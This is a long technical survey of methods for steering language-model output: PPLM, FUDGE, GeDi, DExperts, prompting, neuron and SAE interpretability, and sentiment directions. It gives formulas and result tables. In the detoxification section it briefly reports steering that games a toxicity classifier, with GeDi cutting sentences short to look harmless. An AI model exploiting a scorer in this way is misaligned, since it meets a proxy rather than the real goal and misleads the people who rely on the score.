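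Gradients can also help rewrite existing text. In *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022) applied PPLM's approach to BART, a model that reconstructs the sentence it receives. Their method took about 100 gradient steps per sentence and could change a sentence's sentiment or add a place name while keeping much of its content. The rewritten sentences are useful for testing other language programs.

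## Steering the output probabilities instead, 2020 to 2021

PPLM gave some control over topic and sentiment, but it was slow. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, timed several methods on the same graphics processor. PPLM took 25.39 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 0.094 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

PPLM also needed new settings for each model. For larger versions of GPT-2, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) chose a step size of 0.25 for sentiment in *GeDi*, instead of the original 0.03. Liu and colleagues, who chose 0.20 for toxicity, lacked the resources to repeat their search for sentiment.

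Several groups therefore changed the model's next-token probabilities instead of its activations. This needs no gradients from the large model, so it also works with models like GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through an interface that returned probabilities. But simple weighted decoding had not helped with sentiment, so the new methods needed a better way to score each candidate token.

### FUDGE: a classifier that looks ahead

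PPLM started from the rule that p(x | a), the probability of a text given an attribute, is proportional to p(x) p(a | x). Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply the same rule to one token at a time:

P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}, a) ∝ P(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) P(a | x_1 … x_i).

The first factor is the language model's ordinary prediction. The second is the probability that the finished text will have attribute a, given the text up to and including the candidate token. Yang and Klein estimate this probability with a small classifier. They train it on texts cut off at every possible point and label each fragment by whether the complete text has the attribute.

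Suppose the text so far is "Do you", the attribute is formality, and there are three candidates:

| Candidate | Language model | Classifier | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| want | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| prefer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| require | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

The last column is each product divided by 0.26, the sum of the products. "Prefer" is now the most likely word, although neither the language model nor the classifier ranks it first.

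With a perfect classifier, this procedure would produce each text x with probability exactly p(x | a). Each step multiplies the model's prediction by P(a | x_1 … x_i) / P(a | x_1 … x_{i−1}). Over the whole text, the product of these ratios simplifies to p(a | x) / p(a), because all the intermediate terms cancel. Multiplying this by p(x) gives p(x | a), by Bayes' rule. In practice the result is only approximate, because the classifier makes mistakes and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

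Because the classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the attribute, it can favour words that don't express the attribute themselves but make it more likely to appear later. For example, one text about space began with "a mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but it made a later mention of "Earth" more likely.

Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM on the same seven topics, without reranking. Raters found 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's, with similar fluency. FUDGE took at most 15 minutes to generate all 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. FUDGE's time does not include training its classifier on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, whereas PPLM's word lists need no training.

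A harder test was to complete a couplet given its first line. The second line had to have the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time and PPLM never did. PPLM's classifiers took GPT-2's last hidden layer as input and were very poor at recognising metre and rhyme, so Yang and Klein suspect that this information is hard to extract from that layer. FUDGE's classifiers used the text itself. An outside classifier can therefore steer text towards a property that may be hard to read from the language model's activations.

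### GeDi: two small language models as a classifier

An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate token separately, which is expensive for a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Krause and colleagues found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model with control codes, as in CTRL, but with one code c for the wanted attribute and another, c̄, for its opposite. Running this model once with each code gives two probabilities for every possible next token. Bayes' rule turns them into a classification:

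P(c | x_1 … x_t) = P(c) P(x_1 … x_t | c)^{α/t} / Σ_{c′} P(c′) P(x_1 … x_t | c′)^{α/t},

where the sum covers c and c̄, and α is a scale that the model learns. Dividing by the length t keeps long texts from producing extreme values. The large model then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

P_LM(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) P(c | x_1 … x_t)^ω,

after the program has removed many of the tokens that fit the attribute badly.

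Comparing the two codes cancels the effect of words that are equally likely with both. Suppose the small model has learned from film reviews, and "cinematic" has a probability of 0.02 with either code. If the text so far is neutral and we ignore the length correction, adding "cinematic" gives a 0.5 probability that the text is positive. If "wonderful" has a probability of 0.010 with the positive code and 0.001 with the negative one, adding it instead raises that probability to 0.91.

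This worked in an experiment where the models continued the openings of book chapters. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from small models trained on film reviews, raters thought 55 to 65 per cent of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2 to 16 per cent when the same models guided GPT-2.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with the largest GPT-2, compared with 3.116 for PPLM and 0.060 without steering. It controlled sentiment slightly better than PPLM when the target was positive, and the difference was larger when the target was negative. On a scale from 1 to 5 for positivity, GeDi's positive texts scored 3.65 and PPLM's 3.53, while GeDi's negative texts scored 1.98 and PPLM's 2.62.

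The exponent ω was 30 in these experiments, whereas it is 1 in Bayes' rule. Raising the classifier scores in the FUDGE example to the power of 30 would give "require" nearly all the probability. The length correction makes GeDi's scores differ less from token to token, which may be one reason the exponent has to be so large.

### DExperts: adding a difference of scores

Liu and colleagues do without a classification step. They train one small language model, the expert, on text with the wanted attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite one. A language model computes a score (a logit) for every token before turning the scores into probabilities. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the large model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

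softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum. This is the same as multiplying each of the large model's probabilities P by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. The formula resembles the offset method for word vectors, but it adds a difference between predictions, which changes with the text.

Liu and colleagues use the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the large model gives "her" a probability of 0.3 and "his" 0.1. Suppose also that the expert assigns "her" half the probability that the anti-expert does, and that both assign "his" the same probability. With α = 2, the weight of "her" falls to 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, below that of "his", even though no list of offensive words would include "her".

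Before adding the difference, the program discards all tokens to which the large model assigns a low probability, so steering cannot cause them to be chosen. In PPLM, strong enough steering could still produce such tokens despite the safeguards.

The table compares the methods on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Toxicity is the chance that an automatic scorer rates at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening as toxic. The sentiment columns show the share of texts that were positive when the target was positive sentiment.

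| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity (toxicity test) | Positive, neutral openings | Positive, negative openings | Perplexity (sentiment test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.52 | 25 | 50% | 0% | 29 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 33 | 53% | 9% | 142 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60 | 86% | 27% | 58 |
| DExperts | 0.13 | 32 | 94% | 36% | 46 |

DExperts took 0.334 seconds to generate 20 tokens, and GeDi took 0.276. With experts trained on only about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of harmless text, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi.

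The sentiment scores are probably somewhat too high for DExperts, because the classifier that produced them was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts. But human raters also preferred DExperts' texts. All the methods had trouble turning a negative opening into a positive text. A larger α gave more control but made the text less fluent.

PPLM's failure to reduce toxicity here may be due to its settings or its classifier. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) applied PPLM to a different model and lowered the same measure from 0.44 to 0.25 for harmless openings, but only from 0.87 to 0.76 for toxic ones. They used 25 continuations both with and without PPLM, which supports the suspicion that unequal numbers had exaggerated the drop in *RealToxicityPrompts*. A much simpler method, generating up to four texts and keeping one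 that a separate classifier labelled harmless, lowered the measure to 0.05 for harmless openings and 0.31 for toxic ones.

### What detoxification did to other text

A detoxified model should still be able to write about every group of people and continue text in every dialect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested this by measuring models' perplexity on harmless tweets after detoxification with PPLM, GeDi, filtering or further training on harmless text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

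Xu and colleagues also had versions of the same tweets in African-American English. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on these as on the White-aligned versions. This ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's exponent ω increased. Perplexity rises sharply when a method makes a few words nearly impossible, so the generated texts need not be hundreds of times worse.

Human ratings showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Xu and colleagues gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked raters to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but all except further training made the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for African-American English, especially in staying on topic. Krause and colleagues had found no loss of quality with GeDi, but they used a larger model and did not test dialects separately.

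The cause is mostly the labelled comments these methods learn from. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so these groups' names appear often in toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data treats the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and steering then moves the generated text away from both. Better labels should therefore help more than a different way of applying the classifier.

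Welbl and colleagues found similar gaps when they removed toxic documents from the training data instead of steering the output. Their strictest filter also made a model with 1.4 billion parameters predict text about as badly as one with 417 million parameters trained on unfiltered data.

They also prove that a filter can be biased without raising the prediction error much. If the filter has at least a probability ε of accepting any given text, it makes no text more than 1/ε times less likely. For a text of n tokens, this adds at most −(ln ε)/n to the error per token. A filter that accepted only one in a hundred texts about women would add at most 0.046 per token on a 100-token text, which is easy to overlook.

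### Why a better score need not mean better text

An automatic toxicity classifier also responds to features that often appear alongside toxicity in its training data. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts and the classifier flags 120 of them, of which 100 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If steering removes 95 of the toxic texts but only 5 of the harmless ones, 15 of the 20 texts still flagged are harmless. Removing those 20 would reduce the number of flagged texts to zero, but people would notice an improvement in only 5 cases.

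Welbl and colleagues found that human toxicity ratings at first fell along with the automatic scores. After strong detoxification, however, people judged most of the texts with very high automatic scores to be harmless. Of the flagged texts from the most strictly filtered model, 30 per cent contained the word "gay".

Steering can also exploit a classifier in ways unrelated to the content. An early version of GeDi sometimes stopped mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues think this happened because the classifier could not give a text a high probability of being harmless until the text had ended, so steering toward harmless text favored ending early. They fixed this by setting the classifier to give harmlessness a high probability from the start.

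Results also depend on which classifier measures them. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) tested 12 systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, on the same data and averaged the scores from several classifiers. Most results were worse than those first published.

### Written requests take over

Instruction tuning, which means training a language model further on written requests and good responses, has since become standard. A user can ask a model trained this way for cheerful text directly, without a classifier or an expert model.

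In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) compared plain requests with steering methods such as FUDGE on an instruction-tuned version of Mistral. For positive text, the request was "Continue the prompt and make the output have a positive sentiment". On a scale from 1 to 10, raters scored the positivity of the resulting texts at 8.11, compared with 7.49 for FUDGE on the same model and 8.04 for texts written by one of the researchers. The scores for avoiding toxicity were 7.86, 7.35 and 7.92, in the same order. These gaps are only slightly larger than the margins of error, but requests also did better on most other tasks. They worked less well for exact constraints, such as writing precisely five words.

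Methods that change output probabilities remain useful for some such constraints. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a review of prompting, notes that they can enforce certain words or lengths but offer little control over tone or the structure of an argument. For example, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, guarantee that a chosen word w appears. They add

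λ max(0, cos(y, w))

to the log-probability of each candidate y, where the cosine compares ordinary word vectors. The strength λ grows as the text gets longer, until the program has to write w.

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) points out that these methods also work with many models without retraining. Some researchers now use them to improve the quality of text rather than to choose an attribute. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) describes contrastive decoding, which uses a small "amateur" model to steer a larger one away from generic text, much as DExperts uses an anti-expert.

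Such methods seem to do little to make instruction-tuned models more truthful. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions that invite common misconceptions. On 100 questions, contrastive decoding gave truthful and informative answers 57 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for ordinary generation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points on 200 questions.

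Written requests are no easier to evaluate. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, one automatic judge scored them 3.1 points higher, while another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored them 3.9 points lower.

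## Single units in transformers, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can steer a model through its output probabilities without knowing how it represents a concept, but to change that representation inside a transformer, they first have to find it. The easiest case would be a single unit, like the one that tracked sentiment in Radford and colleagues' LSTM. Several groups have looked for such units in transformers, and their results depended partly on which part of the model they searched.

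### Where a single unit could have a meaning

Single units that represent a concept are unlikely in the residual stream, because its axes have no special status. If we rotate the stream h with a matrix R and replace the weights W applied to it with WR⁻¹, the result is the same: WR⁻¹ · Rh = Wh. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes non-privileged. There is no obvious reason why training would align a concept with one of them.

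In the feed-forward block, a rotation does change the result. If the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes are therefore privileged, so there is some reason to expect concepts to line up with units, although they may not.

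Many papers use the word "neuron" for coordinates in both places, which makes their results harder to compare.

### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, tested every unit in several transformers as a detector for each of 1,641 concepts. They defined each concept by sentences that contain a word in a particular dictionary sense, and compared these with other sentences. For 1,344 concepts, the comparison sentences did not contain the word. For the remaining 297, they contained it in a different sense, such as "note" meaning a reminder instead of a musical tone.

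Suau and colleagues took each unit's highest value across the tokens of each sentence. They then calculated each unit's average precision for a concept, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept gets a higher value than every sentence without it. In RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, they examined 221,184 units. For almost all of the 1,344 easier concepts, the best unit scored above 0.90, and the median concept had seven units above 0.95. Results for the 297 harder concepts varied widely.

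Passing the easier test may be weak evidence that a unit detects a concept, because a unit that detects the word itself would also pass. This would also explain why the early layers did best on the easier concepts, while the first few blocks detected few of the harder ones.

In GPT-2 large, the expanding layers of the feed-forward blocks detected over ten times as many concepts as the layers that map back to the size of the residual stream. The expanding layers have only four times as many units, so the number of units alone doesn't explain the difference, which fits the argument about privileged axes.

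Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, used these "expert units" to control text. They took the k best units for a concept and fixed each one at its average value on sentences with the concept, regardless of the preceding text. In an example with the concept "bird", they gave GPT-2 large the opening "Once upon a time". With 40 units fixed, the text did not mention birds, with 60 it mentioned house sparrows, and with 200 it ended by repeating the word "bird".

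For most concepts the evidence consists of sample texts like these, but the researchers measured the effect on gender. They used 1,037 openings that mention an occupation and increased k until GPT-2 medium was equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". This took a median of 15 units, and the text had lower perplexity than text from PPLM or FUDGE, which they ran with default settings and a one-word list. Three units were sometimes enough to steer the text. A small group of units can therefore give some control, but the bird example needed dozens, and the useful range before the text broke down was narrow.

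### Sparse probing

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained linear probes that could use at most k units. With k = 1, the probe finds the single unit that best predicts a feature. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All the units came from the feed-forward blocks, just after the nonlinear function.

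Some units closely tracked the kind of text in the input, such as French, patent documents or code in the programming language Go. The Go unit activated on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word.

To test whether the models use these units, Gurnee and colleagues set one unit to zero on every token and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The studies of the sentiment neuron did not include this test. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 feed-forward units, zeroing a French unit raised the prediction error on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2 per cent. Perhaps other units in the larger model carry much of the same information.

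It is also hard to show that a unit represents only one thing. The French unit activated on French names in English text, and many of the code units were inactive in comments. Another unit appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings. The score was still high because the test used randomly chosen tokens, few of which were in section headings.

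Larger models needed fewer units per feature on average, but this varied by feature. Some features had a dedicated unit only in larger models. Others seemed to split. Where a smaller model has a single unit for capital letters, a larger one might have separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Units for people and topics in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied single units in the image-processing half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In the versions they examined, this half is a convolutional network, not a transformer. They checked 50 units from its last convolutional layer and judged 76 per cent to be interpretable. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

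One unit activates for photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the written word "spider". Another responds to Donald Trump, and the researchers tested it by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90 per cent of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence, his vice-president, activated the unit more weakly.

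OpenAI's announcement of this work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a way to exploit such units. One unit responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", and writing "$$$" over a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This suggests that the classification depends on the unit, but it is weaker evidence than clamping the unit would be, because the text changes the input and may affect many other units.

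Even in CLIP, many concepts have no unit of their own. The model can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. CLIP also uses combinations of units to represent most of the people it recognises.

### Judging a unit by its top examples

Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be misleading. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and examined the 768 coordinates of its last layer at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence.

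In a collection of questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Someone who looked at only one collection would have been confident in a wrong explanation of what the unit responds to.

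The researchers then had pairs of people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences.

| Sentences shown | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT's embedding space, where similar sentences lie close together and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, and the topic changes with the collection.

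Some of the structure was real. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. For 1.9 per cent of pairs, it did so in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

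These coordinates belong to the residual stream, where we expect units to be no more meaningful than random directions. But the examples that activate a unit most can also mislead for feed-forward units. Gurnee and colleagues found a unit in the smallest Pythia model that activates on "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were fragments of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

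### Rankings that disagree

Another approach is to rank all units by their relevance to a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways of doing this. One compares a unit's average value with and without the concept, and another uses the weights of a probe with an L1 penalty.

For parts of speech in BERT, they took the top 10, 30 or 50 units from each method. They scored each pair of methods by dividing the number of units both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. The method that agreed most with the others had an average score of 0.27, and the one that agreed least had 0.09. Random choices scored 0.02. A score of 0.27 means that two lists of equal length share about 40 per cent of their units. Fan and colleagues reported higher agreement among the best methods, at over 60 per cent.

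It is difficult to tell which ranking is right. A probe using 100 randomly chosen units reached 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 95 to 98 per cent for 100 units the methods chose. Random sets of units also did well in Donnelly and Roegiest's tests of the sentiment network. If the information is spread this widely, several rankings can be reasonable.

### Three concepts in two units

Superposition would explain both why one unit responds to unrelated inputs and why one concept involves many units. Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent whether a text is about music, chess or cooking. It can use three directions at angles of 120 degrees:

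music = (1, 0), chess = (−0.5, 0.87), cooking = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a topic, we project the activation on its direction and then apply ReLU.

| Topics present | Activation | Projections (music, chess, cooking) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Cooking | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Music and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
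| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when a text contains only one topic, but wrong when it contains several. If each topic independently occurs in 5 per cent of texts, only 0.7 per cent of texts contain two or more. If each occurs in half of all texts, half of the texts contain two or more, and the readings are wrong too often to be useful. Neither unit has a simple meaning, and clamping the first one would change the readings for all three topics.

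*Toy Models of Superposition* studied when networks learn such arrangements. In its experiments, x is a list of concept values, each of which is 0 most of the time in the sparse case. The network compresses the list to h = Wx, which has fewer numbers, and reconstructs it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimised the squared error for each concept, weighted by the concept's importance. With five concepts and two units, the network stored more concepts when they were rarer. When all of them were usually present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

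Without the ReLU, the network never stored more concepts than it had units, because each extra concept would have disturbed the readings of the others, adding at least as much error as storing it removed. ReLU removes negative disturbances like the −0.5 in the table, and a negative b can also remove small positive ones. With two concepts and one unit, changing the concepts' rarity and relative importance can make the best solution switch suddenly between ignoring one concept, giving it the unit to itself, and storing both in opposite directions.

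These networks were tiny and trained on artificial data, and the researchers say it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Still, the results suggest one reason sentiment was so prominent in the network trained on reviews. Sentiment is useful to that network and present in nearly every review, so we might expect it to have its own direction.

Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like superposition in real language models. They looked for units that respond to compound words, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many units passed this test, but they also responded to a wide variety of other phrases. The summed activations of three "social security" units separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. Two-word phrases suit superposition well because at most one can end at any given token.

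### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores concepts in superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activations of the larger model. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe it, an SAE turns an activation x into a longer list of feature values,

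f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where g is usually ReLU. A second table of weights then reconstructs x by adding up one direction for each feature, multiplied by the feature's value. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values, typically their sum (the L1 penalty), so that only a few features are active at a time.

The three topics show why this can work without labels. Suppose each feature's direction has length 1. An SAE with features along the axes needs two of them, with values 0.5 and 0.87, to reconstruct the activation for chess, (−0.5, 0.87), so the penalty is proportional to their sum, 1.37. With a feature along the chess direction, it needs only that one, with a value of 1. Training therefore favours the topic directions, as long as the topics rarely occur together.

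*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a set of SAEs for the residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-2B that has 425,984 features in total, far more than the model's 239,616 feed-forward units. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, often with the help of another language model. Researchers can also clamp features to change a model's behaviour.

### Are the features better than the units?

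In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave two Gemma-2 models factual questions and removed either active SAE features or the feed-forward units that an established method had linked to the facts. Removing features from the residual stream lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85 per cent, nearly twice as much as removing units. The features were also easier to interpret. Another language model's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real values, roughly four times as high as for units.

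The features with the largest effect came from the residual stream, while the units came from the feed-forward blocks, so the two also differ in location. But features from the feed-forward blocks had almost as large an effect. A bigger concern is that Chen and colleagues removed a feature by replacing the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction errors.

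Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *MIB*, using a test of whether researchers can locate a particular step in a computation. In 17 + 25, for example, the model may store the fact that it has to carry a 1. The researchers take the coordinates or features thought to hold this fact and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If they have found the right place, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

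The table shows how often such replacements had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. For the first two methods, a program learned which coordinates or features to replace, while for the third it learned new directions specifically for the task.

| Step to locate | Model | Plain coordinates | SAE features | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Gemma-2 2B | 63% | 54% | 76% |
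| Position of the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 55% | 74% |
| The answer itself | Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 70% | 88% |
| The answer itself | Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 74% | 88% |
| Carrying a 1 | Gemma-2 2B | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Carrying a 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 38% | 54% |

The SAE features never did better than the plain coordinates of the residual stream, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. This suggests that the SAEs had not split the activations into the parts that the model uses for these tasks. It doesn't show that any single coordinate has a meaning of its own, because the program could select any number of them.

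Other methods have since done better on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by regions of the space as well as directions. Its method beat the other unsupervised methods and often steered models better than SAEs.

The strongest case for single units comes from Arora and colleagues. They argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the output of the feed-forward block, because it has already been mapped back to the size of the residual stream, where individual axes have no special status. They used the activations inside the block and tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, for example whether it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". To find how many units this takes, they kept some units unchanged, set all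 the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained.

Switching to the activations inside the block reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. With a better estimate of each unit's importance as well, about 200 units preserved nearly all of the preference, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. It took about as many SAE features to do the same. Unlike SAE features, units are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

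Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 important units and chose 23 with especially clear descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single unit in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

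This is much better evidence of control than the ten samples from the sentiment neuron, but the task is narrow and its questions have a fixed form. The unit is only one of four in its group, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set of units for a task is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

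## Concept directions in transformers, 2023 to 2026

Controlling a transformer through single units usually meant finding dozens or hundreds of them for one concept. In the residual stream, it is more natural to look for directions. Since 2023, researchers have found them for many concepts, and have changed or removed some while the model was running. Sentiment allows the closest comparison with earlier work, because studies of the 2017 sentiment unit left out several such tests.

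### Five ways to find a sentiment direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote short film reviews from a template, recorded the residual stream at about 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, and computed a direction in each layer by five methods:

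- the difference between the averages for positive and negative adjectives
- the weights of a linear probe
- the first principal component
- the difference between the centres of two groups that a clustering algorithm forms without labels
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the value along it between two texts changes the model's answer as much as possible.

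In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy versions of the same direction. But a cosine of 0.73 is an angle of 43 degrees, so the methods give only roughly the same direction.

Each sentiment direction involved many units, and no single unit stood out as one had in the 2017 network. The directions also worked on ordinary web text. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge the sentiment of the words with the most extreme readings, its judgements matched the readings 78 to 89 per cent of the time.

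### Swapping and removing sentiment

To test whether the direction affects the output, the researchers paired phrases from the Stanford treebank that had opposite sentiment and the same number of tokens. They asked Pythia-1.4b for the sentiment of one phrase, but replaced the value along the direction d with the value from the other phrase:

h′ = h + (s_other − s) d, where s = h · d.

Everything perpendicular to d stays the same. The table shows how often this change reversed the model's preference between a positive and a negative answer at each method's best layer.

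| Direction | Template reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Clustering | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

On natural text, only DAS reversed more than half of the answers. It had an advantage because it is trained to produce exactly this effect, although only on template reviews. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit, or push activations to values that the model does not normally produce. Letting DAS use two or three directions lowered the treebank result to 49 and 39 per cent respectively.

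They also removed the DAS directions from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. They tested the model on treebank reviews that contained a comma and that it had classified correctly before the removal, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. It fell to 62 per cent, which is 76 per cent of the way down to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

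The drop is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the model had to produce its own answer without it, unlike in the tests of the 2017 unit. But the model does not use only this direction. In GPT-2 small, the researchers identified nine attention heads (parts of attention layers that work in parallel) that handle the template reviews. Swapping all of these heads' output at the adjective and verb reversed 97 per cent of answers, while swapping only the part along the sentiment direction reversed 58 per cent.

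### Negation, commas and names

The reading for a word can change from layer to layer. In "Don't doubt it", the reading at "doubt" is negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and positive in later ones. Across 27 such examples, the sign changed between the first and tenth layers in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Some single units seem to take part in this change. For example, one unit in an early layer activates on "hesitate" when the word follows a negation.

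Adding a fixed vector for positive sentiment in an early layer might therefore make a negated phrase more negative, while adding it in a later layer would shift the sentiment of the whole phrase.

Language models also represent sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, both receive an invitation, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. They then replaced the values that later tokens read from parts of the story with those from a version in which the preferences were reversed. Replacing only the values at the words before the comma ("John hates parties") reduced how strongly the model favoured the right answer by 38 per cent. Replacing only those at the commas reduced it by 37 per cent, and replacing both reduced it by 75 per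 cent.

Other attention heads copied the information from the comma to the repeated name near the end of the story, where the last token could access it. The model relied more on such summaries when they were further back. In stories with full stops after the preferences, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases, rising to 1.15 times with 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between.

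In the treebank reviews, removing the sentiment direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half of the total loss. The value of the 2017 sentiment neuron had also changed a lot at the ends of phrases and sentences. Storing a summary is more surprising in a transformer, which can attend to every earlier word, than in an LSTM, which has to carry one forward. An intervention that changes only the emotional words would miss the sentiment stored at commas.

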